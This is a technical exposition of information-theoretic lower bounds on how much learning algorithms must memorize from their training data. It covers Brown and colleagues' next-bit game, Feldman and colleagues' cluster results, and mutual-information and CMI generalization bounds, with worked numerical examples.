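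Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will probably never appear again, and forgetting these singletons would have almost no effect on accuracy. But one example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is, so the learner can't identify which singletons are safe to forget. Brown and colleagues construct an extreme case with 2^n subpopulations, where about n of them share half the probability and the rest share the other half. Roughly 80% of the examples are then singletons, and more than 60% of these come from the very rare subpopulations. A near-optimal learner must still keep every singleton, provided the strings are much longer than the n bits needed to name a subpopulation.

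### Alice sends the model and Bob predicts

The proof treats learning as a two-player game. Alice receives one training example and sends Bob a single message, to which he can't reply. Bob receives a test prefix from the same subpopulation and has to predict the next bit. The message represents the model, which must also be finished before the test is known.

Communication theorists had already studied a simpler game called augmented indexing. Alice has d random bits, and Bob has a position i and all the bits before it. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name bit i. *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (Feldman and Xiao, 2014) proves that if Bob may err with probability p, the message needs at least (1 − h(p)) · d bits. For 1,000 bits and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 531 bits. This equals the bit-by-bit bound for a decoder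 that has only the model, because the earlier bits reveal nothing about the next one. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) uses a version in which Bob has all the later bits instead of the earlier ones.

The next-bit game differs in two ways. Alice's string has a random length, so it may not include the bit Bob needs, and noise may have changed the copies that Alice and Bob see.

Any learning algorithm gives Alice a strategy. She takes her one example, generates the other n − 1 by drawing new reference strings for other subpopulations, trains on the collection, and sends Bob the model. This collection has the same distribution as a real dataset in which her example is a singleton, so Bob's error rate equals the algorithm's error rate on tests from singleton subpopulations.

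This step requires the subpopulations to be independent, because otherwise Alice couldn't make up the other examples without knowing more about her own reference string. Independence is a strong assumption for language. If the 1,000 reference strings were copies of only ten originals, the learner would see each original about 100 times and could correct most of the noise by majority vote. It would then need to keep only the ten strings and a record of which subpopulation uses which. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification, but they believe weaker results would hold without it. They think the important conditions are that examples mix useful and irrelevant information about their subpopulation and that the learner can't tell which is which.

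### The proof for one example

The hidden variable V is Alice's string, which is her prefix followed by her label. Its length L is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to d, so the average length is (d + 1)/2. Bob has to predict the bit at position B, where B is also equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to d.

The proof first finds the cases in which a correct prediction reveals one of Alice's bits. Brown and colleagues define a "good event", which happens when both of these conditions hold:

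- Alice's string is long enough to include position B.
- No coin flip has replaced the bit at that position, either in Alice's string or in the test label.

The probability of the good event is

((d + 1)/(2d)) · (1 − δ)²

or slightly over one half when there is no noise. When it happens, the right answer is Alice's bit V_B, so Bob is correct exactly when he names that bit. Otherwise, the right answer is independent of everything Alice and Bob have seen, and every strategy is wrong half the time.

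Let γ be Bob's error rate when the good event happens. The best strategy has γ = 0, because Alice can simply send her whole string. Any excess error must therefore come from the good event, and ε equals γ times its probability. Since that probability is at least (1 − δ)²/2,

γ ≤ 2ε/(1 − δ)²

Without noise, an excess error of 1% gives γ ≤ 2%, as in the simpler version of this task described earlier.

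The next step is to bound the uncertainty about the whole string. Suppose that L = ℓ. By the chain rule,

H(V|M, L = ℓ) = H(V₁|M) + H(V₂|M,V₁) + … + H(V_ℓ|M,V₁,…,V_ℓ₋₁)

where every term on the right is also conditional on L = ℓ. Each term is the uncertainty about one bit for someone who has the model and Alice's earlier bits. Bob is in nearly the same position, except that his test prefix is a separately corrupted copy of the earlier bits. His copy can't be more informative about the next bit than Alice's own, so his uncertainty is at least as large as the term in the sum.

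The proof requires only Bob's average error rate across positions. Given the good event, B is equally likely to be any position from 1 to ℓ, so the average of the ℓ terms is at most Bob's uncertainty about the bit at a random position. By Fano's inequality, this uncertainty is at most h(γ_ℓ), where γ_ℓ is his error rate in the good event for strings of length ℓ. The sum is therefore at most ℓ · h(γ_ℓ).

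We can safely consider only the good event because, for a given length, the bits of Alice's string are fair and independent whether or not the event happens.

It remains to average over lengths. Bob may do well on some lengths and badly on others, but h is concave, so the average of ℓ · h(γ_ℓ) is at most

((d + 1)/2) · h(γ)

The average inside h has to weight each γ_ℓ in proportion to ℓ. This weighted average equals γ because a string of 1,000 bits is ten times as likely as a string of 100 bits to include the bit Bob needs.

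Finally, the length itself is uncertain. It contributes log d bits to the entropy of V, but at most log d bits to the uncertainty that remains after Bob sees the model. The two cancel in the lower bound, which is

I(V;M) ≥ ((d + 1)/2) · (1 − h(2ε/(1 − δ)²))

Here d is the length of the reference strings, ε is the excess error over the best learner, and δ is the probability that a coin flip replaces a bit. The formula applies when the quantity inside h is at most one half.

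For d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound is 500.5 × (1 − h(0.02)), or about 430 bits. On average, Alice's string has 500.5 random bits, so the model must carry at least 86% of them. For other error rates, still without noise:

| Excess error ε (percentage points) | Highest possible γ | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 490 |
| 1 | 2% | 430 |
| 5 | 10% | 266 |
| 10 | 20% | 139 |
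| 25 | 50% | 0 |

The best learner is wrong about 25% of the time in this game, so the last row describes a learner that flips a coin for every answer.

### Keeping a string without making it extractable

Bob gets the earlier bits with his test and predicts only the next one, so he doesn't have to reconstruct Alice's string from the model alone. An attacker who has only the model could start with an empty prefix, predict the first bit, add it to the prefix, and repeat, much as chatbots generate text. But the accuracy guarantee covers only prefixes that come from the reference string, so it stops applying after the first mistake. Even if the model kept its 2% error rate throughout and its mistakes were independent, the attacker would copy 500 bits perfectly only about once in 24,000 attempts.

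A learner could also make extraction much harder on purpose. Suppose the reference strings have 100,000 bits and there is no noise. The learner encrypts each training string after its first 128 bits, using those bits as the key, and then discards the key. Anyone who asks for a later bit supplies the key in the prefix, so the model can decrypt the string and answer. It has to guess only when the prefix is shorter than 128 bits, which adds about 0.06 percentage points to the error rate. Given the model, a string that is typically tens of thousands of bits long has at most 2^128 possible values, so the model carries nearly all the information in the string. But an attacker without the prefix couldn't try all the keys, or recognize the right one, since any key would produce random-looking bits.

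The theorem doesn't guarantee that extraction is practical, but Brown and colleagues recovered nearly all the bits of singletons from ordinary classifiers trained on a different task, clustering binary strings.

### Why the excess depends on noise

The 430 bits in the example without noise are not excess memorization, because Alice's string is an exact piece of the reference string, which belongs to P. Someone who knows P has only the length of her string left to learn, and that length has at most log 1,000, or about 10 bits, of entropy.

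With noise, Alice's string also contains copying errors that P doesn't determine. Suppose δ = 0.1, so that each bit is wrong 5% of the time. With only one example, the learner can't tell which bits are wrong. Each bit is still its best guess at the matching bit of the reference string, so it has to keep them all, including the wrong ones. An observer who knows the reference string can find the errors by comparing it with what the model has kept.

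To bound the excess, Brown and colleagues use their subtraction formula, which requires the most that the example could reveal about P. Each bit of Alice's string is a copy of a reference bit with error rate δ/2, so it carries 1 − h(δ/2) bits about P. The whole string carries ((d + 1)/2) · (1 − h(δ/2)) bits on average. Subtracting this from the previous bound gives

I(V;M|P) ≥ ((d + 1)/2) · (h(δ/2) − h(2ε/(1 − δ)²))

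The first term in the brackets is the entropy of the error in each bit, and the second lowers the bound to account for the learner's own mistakes. If δ = 0, the first term is zero and the formula gives no positive bound.

For d = 1,000 and an excess error of 0.1 percentage points, the amounts in bits are:

| Noise δ | Minimum kept in total | Most that can be about P | Minimum excess memorization |
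|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 501 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 488 | 357 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 481 | 195 | 286 |
| 0.6 | 452 | 59 | 393 |

More noise makes more of the string specific to the sample, but it also makes memory less useful, because the training string and the test label agree less often. At δ = 0.9 the minimum excess falls to about 136 bits. The best learner is then right only about 50.25% of the time, so a guarantee of coming within one percentage point of it would be worthless, because a learner that flips coins would meet it.

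The sample-specific part can take forms other than flipped bits. Brown and colleagues also apply their result to learning a threshold, where the unknown is a d-bit number c and the learner must say whether c is at least as large as a given number. They build each given number from a prefix followed by a 1 and then zeros. If c is 1001011 and the prefix is 1001, the given number is 1001100. c is smaller because its next bit after the prefix is 0, so answering the question amounts to predicting that bit.

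In half of the examples, the prefix is random and independent of c. The learner can't distinguish these examples from the others, so it must keep about d/2 bits either way. On average, though, an example contains only about d/4 bits of information about c. A learner very close to the best accuracy must therefore have about d/4 bits of excess memorization, or 250 bits for d = 1,000. Earlier lower bounds for thresholds, including one by Bassily and colleagues, grew no faster than log d.

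### From one string to all the singletons

A real learner must handle all the subpopulations at once, and its guarantee covers only the average over all tests. In the next-bit task, the best learner treats each subpopulation separately, and no other learner can beat it on any type of test. An algorithm therefore can't offset extra error on singletons by beating the best learner elsewhere. In the uniform case, singleton subpopulations supply a fraction 1/e of the tests, so an overall excess error of ε allows an excess error of at most e · ε, or about 2.7 · ε, on those tests.

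The reference strings are independent, so the information about different singletons adds up. Concavity again covers the possibility that the learner does better on some than on others. If V now stands for all the singletons together, the bound for the uniform case is approximately

I(V;M|P) ≥ (n/e) · ((d + 1)/2) · (h(δ/2) − h(2e · ε/(1 − δ)²))

Brown and colleagues' general theorem also subtracts up to n · log N bits, because the names of the singleton subpopulations could reveal something about how common each one is. In the uniform case, the learner already knows the frequencies, so the names reveal nothing about P.

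With 1,000 examples from 1,000 subpopulations, d = 1,000, and δ = 0.1, the 368 singletons contain about 184,000 random bits. A model with an excess error of 0.1 percentage points must carry at least 174,000 bits of information about them, so its file must be at least 22 kilobytes. The copying errors in the singletons have an entropy of about 53,000 bits. At least 42,000 bits of what the model carries, about 80% of that entropy, are excess memorization.

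As ε approaches zero and the strings grow longer, this share approaches 100%. The model must carry almost all the information about its singletons that P doesn't determine. Brown and colleagues describe this as memorizing whole examples, and no method of compression can avoid this memorization without raising the error rate. For their clustering task, they prove only that the model must keep a constant fraction of the information, but they conjecture that this fraction is also close to 100%.

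The theorem also limits private learning. Under differential privacy with a parameter of 1, changing one training record can make any given model at most about 2.7 times as likely. Brown and colleagues' upper bound on excess memorization for such algorithms comes to about two bits per training example. In the example above, getting within 0.1 percentage points of the best error rate requires 42 bits per training example, so a private learner can't do it. With the privacy limit, the formula gives an excess error of at least about 0.7 percentage points.

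### How far the result reaches

The requirement follows from near-optimal accuracy, so a learner can avoid it by accepting more errors. In the uniform case without noise, the best learner is wrong on about 32% of tests, mainly because many tests require bits that no training example contains. A learner that discarded every singleton and guessed on the corresponding tests would be wrong on about 41%.

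The answer also depends on how memorization is defined and what form the model takes. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews several such results and concludes that memorization is unavoidable for some outputs and classes of learner, but that randomized compression of the trained model can avoid it in other cases. The next-bit theorem still applies after compression, because it covers any message that lets Bob predict accurately, including a compressed model.

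The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far results like this theorem extend to more typical data. Real text has rare subpopulations and irrelevant details, as the theorem requires, but its subpopulations share vocabulary, grammar and facts, so a model can often predict the next word of a rare document from what it learned from other documents. The theorem is most relevant to details that a model could not infer from the rest of the data, such as a phone number that appears once.

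Feldman and colleagues criticize the lower bounds of Brown and colleagues as fragile because they count only subpopulations with a single example, called singletons. For singletons to remain common, the number of subpopulations has to grow with the amount of data. With 1,000 subpopulations, a dataset of 2,000 examples has about 271 singletons on average, while one of 10,000 has fewer than one, and the lower bound almost disappears.

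## How does required memorization change as examples accumulate?

The next-bit theorem counts only training examples that are alone in their subpopulation, or cluster. Feldman and colleagues study how much information a model must keep when it has two, ten or a hundred examples from the same cluster. The model's task is to decide whether a new point comes from this cluster or from the background.

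Fano's inequality alone gives only a weak bound for such a model. The answer has one bit of entropy, so even if the model is always right, the inequality shows only that it carries at least one bit of information. If the model is wrong a third of the time, the bound falls to 1 − h(1/3) ≈ 0.08 bits. The proof for the next-bit task could add up the bounds from different tests because they covered different bits of a long string, but here every test is about the same cluster. To get from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, the proof has to use the fact that a training point and a test point from the same cluster are only weakly related.

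### Strong data processing inequalities

For the chain V → S → M, the ordinary data processing inequality is I(V;M) ≤ I(S;M). A strong data processing inequality adds a factor ρ below one:

I(V;M) ≤ ρ · I(S;M)

The factor ρ depends on how V and S are related, but not on how the model is computed from S. Rearranging the inequality shows that a model carries at least 1/ρ times as much information about S as about V.

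If S copies a fair bit V with error probability e, then ρ = (1 − 2e)². In the earlier example, training flips a bit one time in ten and the decoder flips the result one time in ten, so ρ is 0.64. The guess carries 0.53 bits about the stored bit, and therefore at most 0.64 × 0.53 ≈ 0.34 bits about the original. The exact amount is 0.32 bits.

The same factor applies to a list of independent bits of any length, if every bit has a copy with the same error rate. If the copies are wrong 49.5% of the time, ρ is 0.0001. Because each copy is such weak evidence about its original, a model that sees only the copies must carry at least 3,333 bits about them to carry a third of a bit about the originals.

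### Choosing among many clusters

Brown and colleagues used a strong data processing inequality for the second task in their paper, hypercube clustering. The data are d-bit strings from many clusters. In each cluster, every position has probability r of being fixed, and a coin flip decides the value that all the cluster's strings share there. At the other positions, each string gets fresh coin flips. The model must name the cluster of a new string. Only the fixed positions help identify the cluster, but a learner with one example from a cluster can't tell which positions those are.

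Two strings from the same cluster always agree at the fixed positions and agree half the time elsewhere, so they agree at any given position with probability (1 + r)/2. The test string is therefore a noisy copy of the training string, with ρ = r².

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters with one 10,000-bit training string each, and r = 0.05. A test string matches its own cluster's training string at about 5,250 positions and each of the others at about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that stores all the training strings and picks the closest one is wrong about 5% of the time.

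Adding up separate lower bounds for each cluster underestimates how much a model must keep if it may be wrong 10% of the time, because recognizing one cluster is much easier than choosing among 1,000. A model that kept only 2,600 positions per cluster could decide whether a string came from one given cluster with an error rate of 10%. If it used the same test to name the cluster, about 100 of the 999 wrong clusters would also seem to match. Brown and colleagues point out that about d/log k bits are enough to recognize any one of k clusters, so the sum would be too low by a factor of about log k.

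The proof instead applies Fano's inequality to the choice among all the clusters. With 1,000 equally likely clusters and a 10% error rate, the model and the test string T together carry at least 8.5 bits about the correct cluster J.

The model alone carries no information about the cluster J, because J is picked after training. The test string alone carries none either, because a string from any cluster looks like 10,000 fair coin flips to someone who doesn't know the fixed positions. By the chain rule, I(T;M|J), the information that the model carries about the test string for someone who knows its cluster, must therefore be at least 8.5 bits.

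For a given cluster, the model depends on the test string only through that cluster's training string. So I(T;M|J) is at most r² = 0.0025 times the information the model carries about a training string, averaged over clusters. Since I(T;M|J) must be at least 8.5 bits, the model must carry an average of at least 8.5/0.0025 = 3,400 bits about each training string. The strings are independent, so the total is at least 3.4 million bits, about a third of the information in the training data. A training string contains only about 500 bits about its cluster, one for each fixed position, so an average of at least 2,900 bits per string are excess memorization.

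Fano's inequality gives a bound of about log k bits, which grows with the number of clusters, k. But r² must also grow in proportion to (log k)/d, where d is the length of each example, or no learner could tell the clusters apart, so the two logarithms cancel. When there are as many equally common clusters as training examples, n, any learner within 10 percentage points of the best error rate must have excess memorization proportional to n · d.

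This method can't prove that a model keeps more than 1/(2 ln 2), or about 72%, of the bits in its singletons. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true share is close to 100%, partly because they proved this for a related problem in which Bob has to decide whether his string resembles Alice's.

### An experiment on synthetic data

To see whether anyone could extract this information in practice, Brown and colleagues trained two common classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, on artificial data from the hypercube task. They used 500 strings of 1,000 bits from 500 clusters, with r at about 0.17. The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could query the trained model, but had no other access.

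The better of two simple attacks on each kind of model recovered, on average, 100% of the singletons' bits from logistic regression and 97.7% from the network, compared with 50% for random guessing. The better attack differed between the two models, and the one that worked better on the network recovered only 67% of the bits from logistic regression.

The attacks recovered far more than the theory guarantees. Logistic regression misclassified 2.7% of new strings from singleton clusters. At that error rate, the argument above guarantees only about a quarter of each singleton's bits.

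In one training run, the attack recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits from a network that still misclassified nearly all new strings from those clusters. Someone who judged the leakage by accuracy on those clusters would have missed it.

These results are evidence about small models that fit every training example in an artificial dataset. They don't show how much an attacker could recover from a larger model, or from one whose developers tried to prevent memorization.

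### From a yes-or-no answer to a lower bound

In the task that Feldman and colleagues study, the problem instance P is the unknown centre of one cluster, and the training data S are n points from that cluster. Each test point is equally likely to be a new point from the cluster or a background point, which is drawn from the average over all the clusters that could have occurred. This average is the same for every P, so the learner can generate background points itself and doesn't need them in its training data.

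Let T now be a new point from the cluster. The model depends on T only through the training data, so the variables form the chain T → S → M. Suppose the model's error rate is at most α. The proof then has three steps:

1. Accuracy requires the model to carry some information about T. Call the minimum C_α, so I(T;M) ≥ C_α.
2. T and S are only weakly related, so I(T;M) ≤ ρ · I(S;M). The model must therefore carry at least C_α/ρ bits about its training data.
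3. P and S satisfy a strong data processing inequality too, with a factor τ, so I(P;M) ≤ τ · I(S;M). At most a fraction τ of what the model carries about the data can be about the distribution.

Excess memorization is I(S;M) − I(P;M), and so

I(S;M|P) ≥ ((1 − τ)/ρ) · C_α, where C_α = (1 − 2α) · log((1 − α)/α)

Feldman and colleagues call the first step "rather standard". It resembles the proof of Fano's inequality that compares the actual experiment with an imaginary one. Here the actual experiment pairs a model with a new point from its own cluster, and the imaginary one pairs it with an unrelated point. The mutual information I(T;M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of these two experiments. An unrelated point has the same distribution as a background point, so the model's error rate measures how well its answers distinguish the two experiments.

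Let a be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a cluster point, and b the probability that it answers "yes" to a background point. Reducing each pair to a yes-or-no answer can't increase the divergence, so

I(T;M) ≥ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The error rate is ((1 − a) + b)/2, so an error of at most α means a − b is at least 1 − 2α. Feldman and colleagues then set a = 1 − α and b = α, which gives C_α. For an error rate of 1/3, C_α is a third of a bit.

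That choice is not quite the minimum. A model that answers "yes" to 72% of cluster points and 38⅔% of background points also has an error rate of 1/3, but the formula then gives 0.329 bits instead of 0.333. The gap is wider at low error rates. At 1%, the true minimum is about 5.6 bits, while C_α is 6.5. The published constant is therefore slightly too large, but this doesn't change how the bound depends on n and d.

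### Gaussian clusters

In the simplest case, the centre P is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each point in the cluster is λ times the centre plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − λ², so a small λ makes the cluster very loose. In each coordinate, a point has a correlation of λ with the centre and λ² with another point from the same cluster. For Gaussian variables, the factor in the strong data processing inequality is the square of the correlation. With one training example, τ is therefore λ² and ρ is λ⁴.

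Take d = 10,000 and λ = 0.1. Then τ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001, and a model with an error rate of 1/3 must have excess memorization of at least

(0.99/0.0001) × (1/3) = 3,300 bits

With the corrected constant, the figure is about 3,260 bits.

A learner can reach this error rate with one example. It stores the training point, multiplies each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the test point, and adds the products. The sum averages 100 for a point from the cluster and 0 for a background point, with a standard deviation of about 100 in both cases. If the learner answers "yes" when the sum is above 50, it is wrong about 31% of the time. If it stores only the sign of each training coordinate, which takes 10,000 bits, it is wrong about 34% of the time.

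λ has to rise to about 0.22 for the same method to reduce the error to 1%. Each coordinate is then more informative, but the model also has to be more accurate, and the minimum is still about 2,500 bits.

### More examples from the same cluster

With n examples, a learner can average them. The noise partly cancels out, and the average is more strongly correlated with a new point than any single example is. For Gaussian data, the average also contains everything that the examples reveal about the centre. Feldman and colleagues can therefore calculate ρ and τ for the average and apply them to the whole dataset. The result is

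I(S;M|P) ≥ ((1 − λ²)/(λ⁴ · n)) · C_α

For d = 10,000, λ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1/3:

| Examples n | ρ | τ | Minimum I(S;M) (bits) | Minimum excess memorization (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3,333 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 363 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.50 | 66 | 33 |

The subtraction formula of Brown and colleagues would fail after a few examples, because ten examples carry about 690 bits about P, more than the minimum of 363. Using τ avoids this problem because τ limits how much information about P the model keeps, not how much the data contain.

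Feldman and colleagues set λ in proportion to d^(−1/4), which makes the clusters about as loose as they can be while a learner can still recognize one from a single example. The bound is then proportional to d/n. They also give a learner that nearly achieves this bound. It averages the examples, keeps only about d/n coordinates of the average, and rounds each one. Its error rate is at most 1%, and its model takes on the order of (d/n) · log(d/n) bits. The result covers values of n up to a small constant times √d. The lower bound still holds for larger n, but it is not known whether any learner can match it there.

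A learner can discard coordinates because the signal grows faster than the noise as the number of coordinates increases. If the learner keeps ℓ coordinates, the signal is proportional to ℓ times the correlation between the stored values and a new point, while the noise is proportional to √ℓ. Doubling the correlation therefore reduces the number of coordinates needed to a quarter. Averaging n Gaussian examples multiplies the correlation by about √n, so the number needed falls in proportion to 1/n.

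In the hypercube task, extra examples help much more, because a position where two examples differ can't be fixed. With r = 0.05, 5% of the positions in a single example are fixed. Two examples agree at about half of the positions, and 9.5% of those are fixed. Among the positions where three examples agree, 17% are fixed. This share nearly doubles with each new example at first, so the required memorization falls to about a quarter each time. Feldman and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to d/2^(2n) for the yes-or-no version of this task, with r proportional to 1/√d, and give a learner that matches it up to a factor of log d. These results hold for n up to a small constant times log d.

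The approximate requirement, as a share of the requirement for one example, is:

| Examples n | Gaussian cluster | Sparse hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% |

Feldman and colleagues also study clusters of bit strings in which each bit is a noisy copy of the corresponding bit in the cluster's centre. Required memorization again falls roughly as d/n until n reaches about √d, if the model file's length is at most polynomial in d. With somewhat more than √d · log d examples, a majority vote at each position almost always recovers the centre exactly. The model then depends on P and hardly at all on the particular sample, so excess memorization can drop almost to zero.

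This last result follows from Fano's inequality, with P as the evidence. Let γ be the probability that the vote gets at least one position wrong. Someone who knows P can guess that the model equals the centre, which is wrong with probability γ, so the remaining uncertainty about the model is at most h(γ) + γ · d bits. With d = 10,000, copies that are wrong 45% of the time, and 4,000 examples, this bound is about 0.2 bits. The model still contains 10,000 bits of information, but nearly all of it is about P, as with the model that stores the publisher's answer key.

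### Many clusters at once

Real datasets have many clusters of different sizes. Feldman and colleagues show that when the clusters are independent, their memorization requirements add up, and each cluster's requirement depends on how many training examples it has and how much better than chance the model does on it. They assume that one example is enough to recognize a cluster with very few errors, which requires clusters to be somewhat tighter when there are more of them.

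Counting memorization from larger clusters makes the bound less fragile than counting singletons alone. In the earlier case of 1,000 clusters and 10,000 training examples, hardly any singletons remain, and a typical cluster has about ten examples. A Gaussian cluster of that size still requires about a tenth as much memorization as a singleton, so the total falls roughly tenfold instead of vanishing.

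The result depends on the shape of the clusters. For hypercube clusters, about log d examples are enough to identify the fixed positions. Brown and colleagues note that the learner can then store a few of them and discard the rest.

Unlike this requirement, membership-based measures of memorization can't exceed one bit per training example. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) therefore treat the two kinds of lower bound as conceptually distinct in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. The earlier point that compression can sometimes avoid memorization comes from *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), which uses a membership-based measure. The next-bit theorem and the theorem for Gaussian clusters both cover compressed models.

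### Does this apply to language models?

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models have to solve many such yes-or-no problems, because predicting the next word requires classifying the text so far. A model represents that text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Represented this way, real text looks like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. To predict well in a rare kind of passage, a model must recognize new passages of that kind from a few examples. Feldman and colleagues use Gaussian clusters as a standard approximation, but acknowledge that real clusters depend on the representation and may not have a simple form.

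The argument makes it plausible that language models face such problems, but it doesn't establish how much they must memorize. The number of dimensions, d, doesn't appear in the Gaussian formula and matters only because the theorem assumes very loose clusters, with λ proportional to d^(−1/4). If λ were 0.5, the minimum for one example and an error rate of 1/3 would be 4 bits, whether the points had a hundred coordinates or a million. Language models learn representations that put similar passages close together, which probably makes λ larger and the requirement smaller. Feldman and colleagues don't measure λ in a real model. The theorem also takes the representation as given, although a language model learns it from the same training data.

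The Gaussian theorem also doesn't show which information a model keeps. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model contains some information about its data from stronger results, such as the one by Brown and colleagues, in which it contains almost all of it. The Gaussian theorem is one of the weaker results. A learner can satisfy it by keeping any sufficiently large set of coordinates, and it may be impossible to reconstruct a sentence from them.

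In the theorem, more examples reduce the need to memorize. Experiments on language models might seem to contradict this. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, reviews evidence that models memorize text word for word only after substantial repetition. Apparent memorization after a single exposure is often reconstruction of templates or common patterns, and most training sequences leave no detectable trace.

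But the two findings concern different kinds of repetition. The n examples in the theorem are separate draws from a cluster, each with its own noise. A second copy of the same document adds no new noise to average out, so it doesn't reduce the requirement. A model can also carry hundreds of bits about a passage without being able to reproduce it. The theorem applies only to models that do better than chance on rare clusters, which a real model may not do.

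Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, study a case in which the total requirement grows with the data. Out of a very large set of plausible claims, a small random subset is true, and the training data contain every true claim. The model gives each claim a score and accepts those above some threshold. Suppose its scores carry at most R bits per true claim, and it accepts a fraction a of the true claims. As true claims become a vanishing share of the total, the fraction b of false claims that it accepts must satisfy

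b ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a))/a)

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for acceptable guesses, (1 − p) · log(1/q) − h(p), solved for q. A model that accepts every true claim and has 10 bits of information about each must accept at least 1 in 1,024 false claims. The facts are random, so learning one doesn't help with any other. The model therefore needs twice as much information to keep the same error rates with twice as many facts.

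None of this information is excess memorization, because the true claims make up P and the training data contain all of them. Xu and colleagues also consider a world with both general rules and arbitrary facts, where training covers only some of the true claims. They split I(S;M) into information about the rules, information about the arbitrary facts given the rules, and excess memorization of which claims were in the sample. All three must fit within the model's limited capacity. In their experiments, training on additional facts that follow from rules didn't necessarily help models distinguish true arbitrary claims from false ones, and more complex rules could increase the capacity needed to do so. The trade-off was less severe for larger models.

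## What do these lower bounds say about generalization and membership?

A model that leaks little information about its training data is guaranteed to generalize, meaning that it does about as well on new examples as on those it trained on. Learning theorists therefore hoped that accurate models would leak little. Lower bounds on leakage show where accurate models must leak too much for this guarantee to help.

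Xu and Raginsky proved the basic result. Suppose that the training data S are n independent examples, and that the loss on each one lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. Then, on average over datasets and training runs,

test error − training error ≤ √(0.35 · I(S;M)/n)

with the information in bits. If a model carries 100 bits about 10,000 training examples, its average gap is at most 5.9 percentage points. If it carries 10,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, and above about 29,000 bits the limit exceeds 100 points and is useless.

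The proof compares the actual experiment with an imaginary one that tests the model on a second dataset not used in training. The imaginary experiment has no gap on average, and I(S;M) measures how much the two experiments differ. The inequality also gives a lower bound on leakage without any decoder. For example, an average gap of 10 points with 10,000 examples implies at least 288 bits of leakage, although a small gap doesn't imply low leakage.

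A learner that ignores its data leaks nothing and has no generalization gap, but it is useless. Theorists needed learners that are accurate and leak little, but for some problems none exist. In the next-bit task, a model trained on 1,000 examples had to carry at least 174,000 bits about them, which puts the upper bound on the gap at about 780 points.

### Threshold functions

A threshold labels a number positive if it is at least some cutoff. Thresholds are easy to learn, however many bits the numbers have. Suppose a learner outputs a threshold that makes no mistakes on its n training examples. That threshold can mislabel a new number only if the number is the largest negative or the smallest positive of all n + 1. The probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.02% for 10,000 examples.

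Bassily and colleagues showed that leakage nevertheless has to grow with the number of bits, d. For every learner that is proper (it outputs a threshold) and consistent (it makes no mistakes on the training data), there is a data distribution on which I(S;M) is at least proportional to (log d)/n². Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, raised this bound to log d for proper and consistent learners, including randomized ones. The earlier proof lost a factor of n² because it relied on an event with a probability of about 1/n². The 2018 proof avoids this loss by using the fact that shuffling the examples before training never increases leakage. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, cites a broader result by Livni and Moran: for any learner of thresholds, proper or not, leakage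 has no upper limit as the range of possible numbers grows.

These results matter less when numbers have limited precision. A proper learner for 64-bit numbers outputs a 64-bit cutoff, so it can't leak more than about 64 bits. With 10,000 examples, the Xu–Raginsky bound then limits the generalization gap to 4.7 percentage points, which is far above the true value of 0.02 points but still informative.

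### Stochastic convex optimization

In stochastic convex optimization, the model is a d-dimensional vector, usually of length at most 1. Each example defines a loss for every possible model. The loss is convex, meaning that halfway between two models it is never higher than the average of their losses. The losses of two models also differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The learner has to find a model whose average loss on new examples is within ε of the lowest possible.

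Some algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, need only about 1/ε² examples for this, however large d is. Livni therefore treats the problem as a simple setting for studying models with far more parameters than training examples.

Livni proves that leakage must still grow with d. For every learner there is a distribution on which I(S;M) is at least proportional to d/(ε⁵ · n⁶), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples the learner needs. At the best possible rate, with ε about 1/√n, this lower bound becomes d/n^3.5. The Xu–Raginsky bound is therefore useless once d is much larger than n^4.5, although the learner's accuracy doesn't depend on d. The constant in the proof is below 10^−28, so the theorem shows how leakage grows but can't be used to predict its size in a real model.

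The proof uses a simple problem. The loss is the squared distance between the model and the example, so the learner only has to estimate an average. Standard arguments that don't involve information show that the gap for this loss is at most about 1/√n for any learner.

### Counting at most one bit per example

An example in Livni's problem has d random entries, so a learner could carry d bits by storing just one example. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies how many examples a learner has to remember, using conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020.

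The setup starts with n pairs of candidates, all independent draws from the data distribution. For each pair, a fair coin decides which member goes into the training data. Let V be the n coin flips and C the full set of candidates. Then

CMI = I(V;M|C)

The hidden variable has n bits of entropy and is independent of C, so remembering one example counts for at most one bit, even if the example is a photograph with millions of pixels. By the chain rule, CMI equals I(S;M) − I(C;M), so it is at most I(S;M).

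For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound is

test error − training error ≤ √(1.39 · CMI/n)

This solves the problem with thresholds. Suppose the learner uses its smallest positive training example as the cutoff. Someone who holds all 20,000 candidates for a training set of 10,000 knows that the cutoff is one of them, so CMI is at most about log 20,000 = 14.3 bits. This limits the gap to 4.5 points, even if the numbers have unlimited precision.

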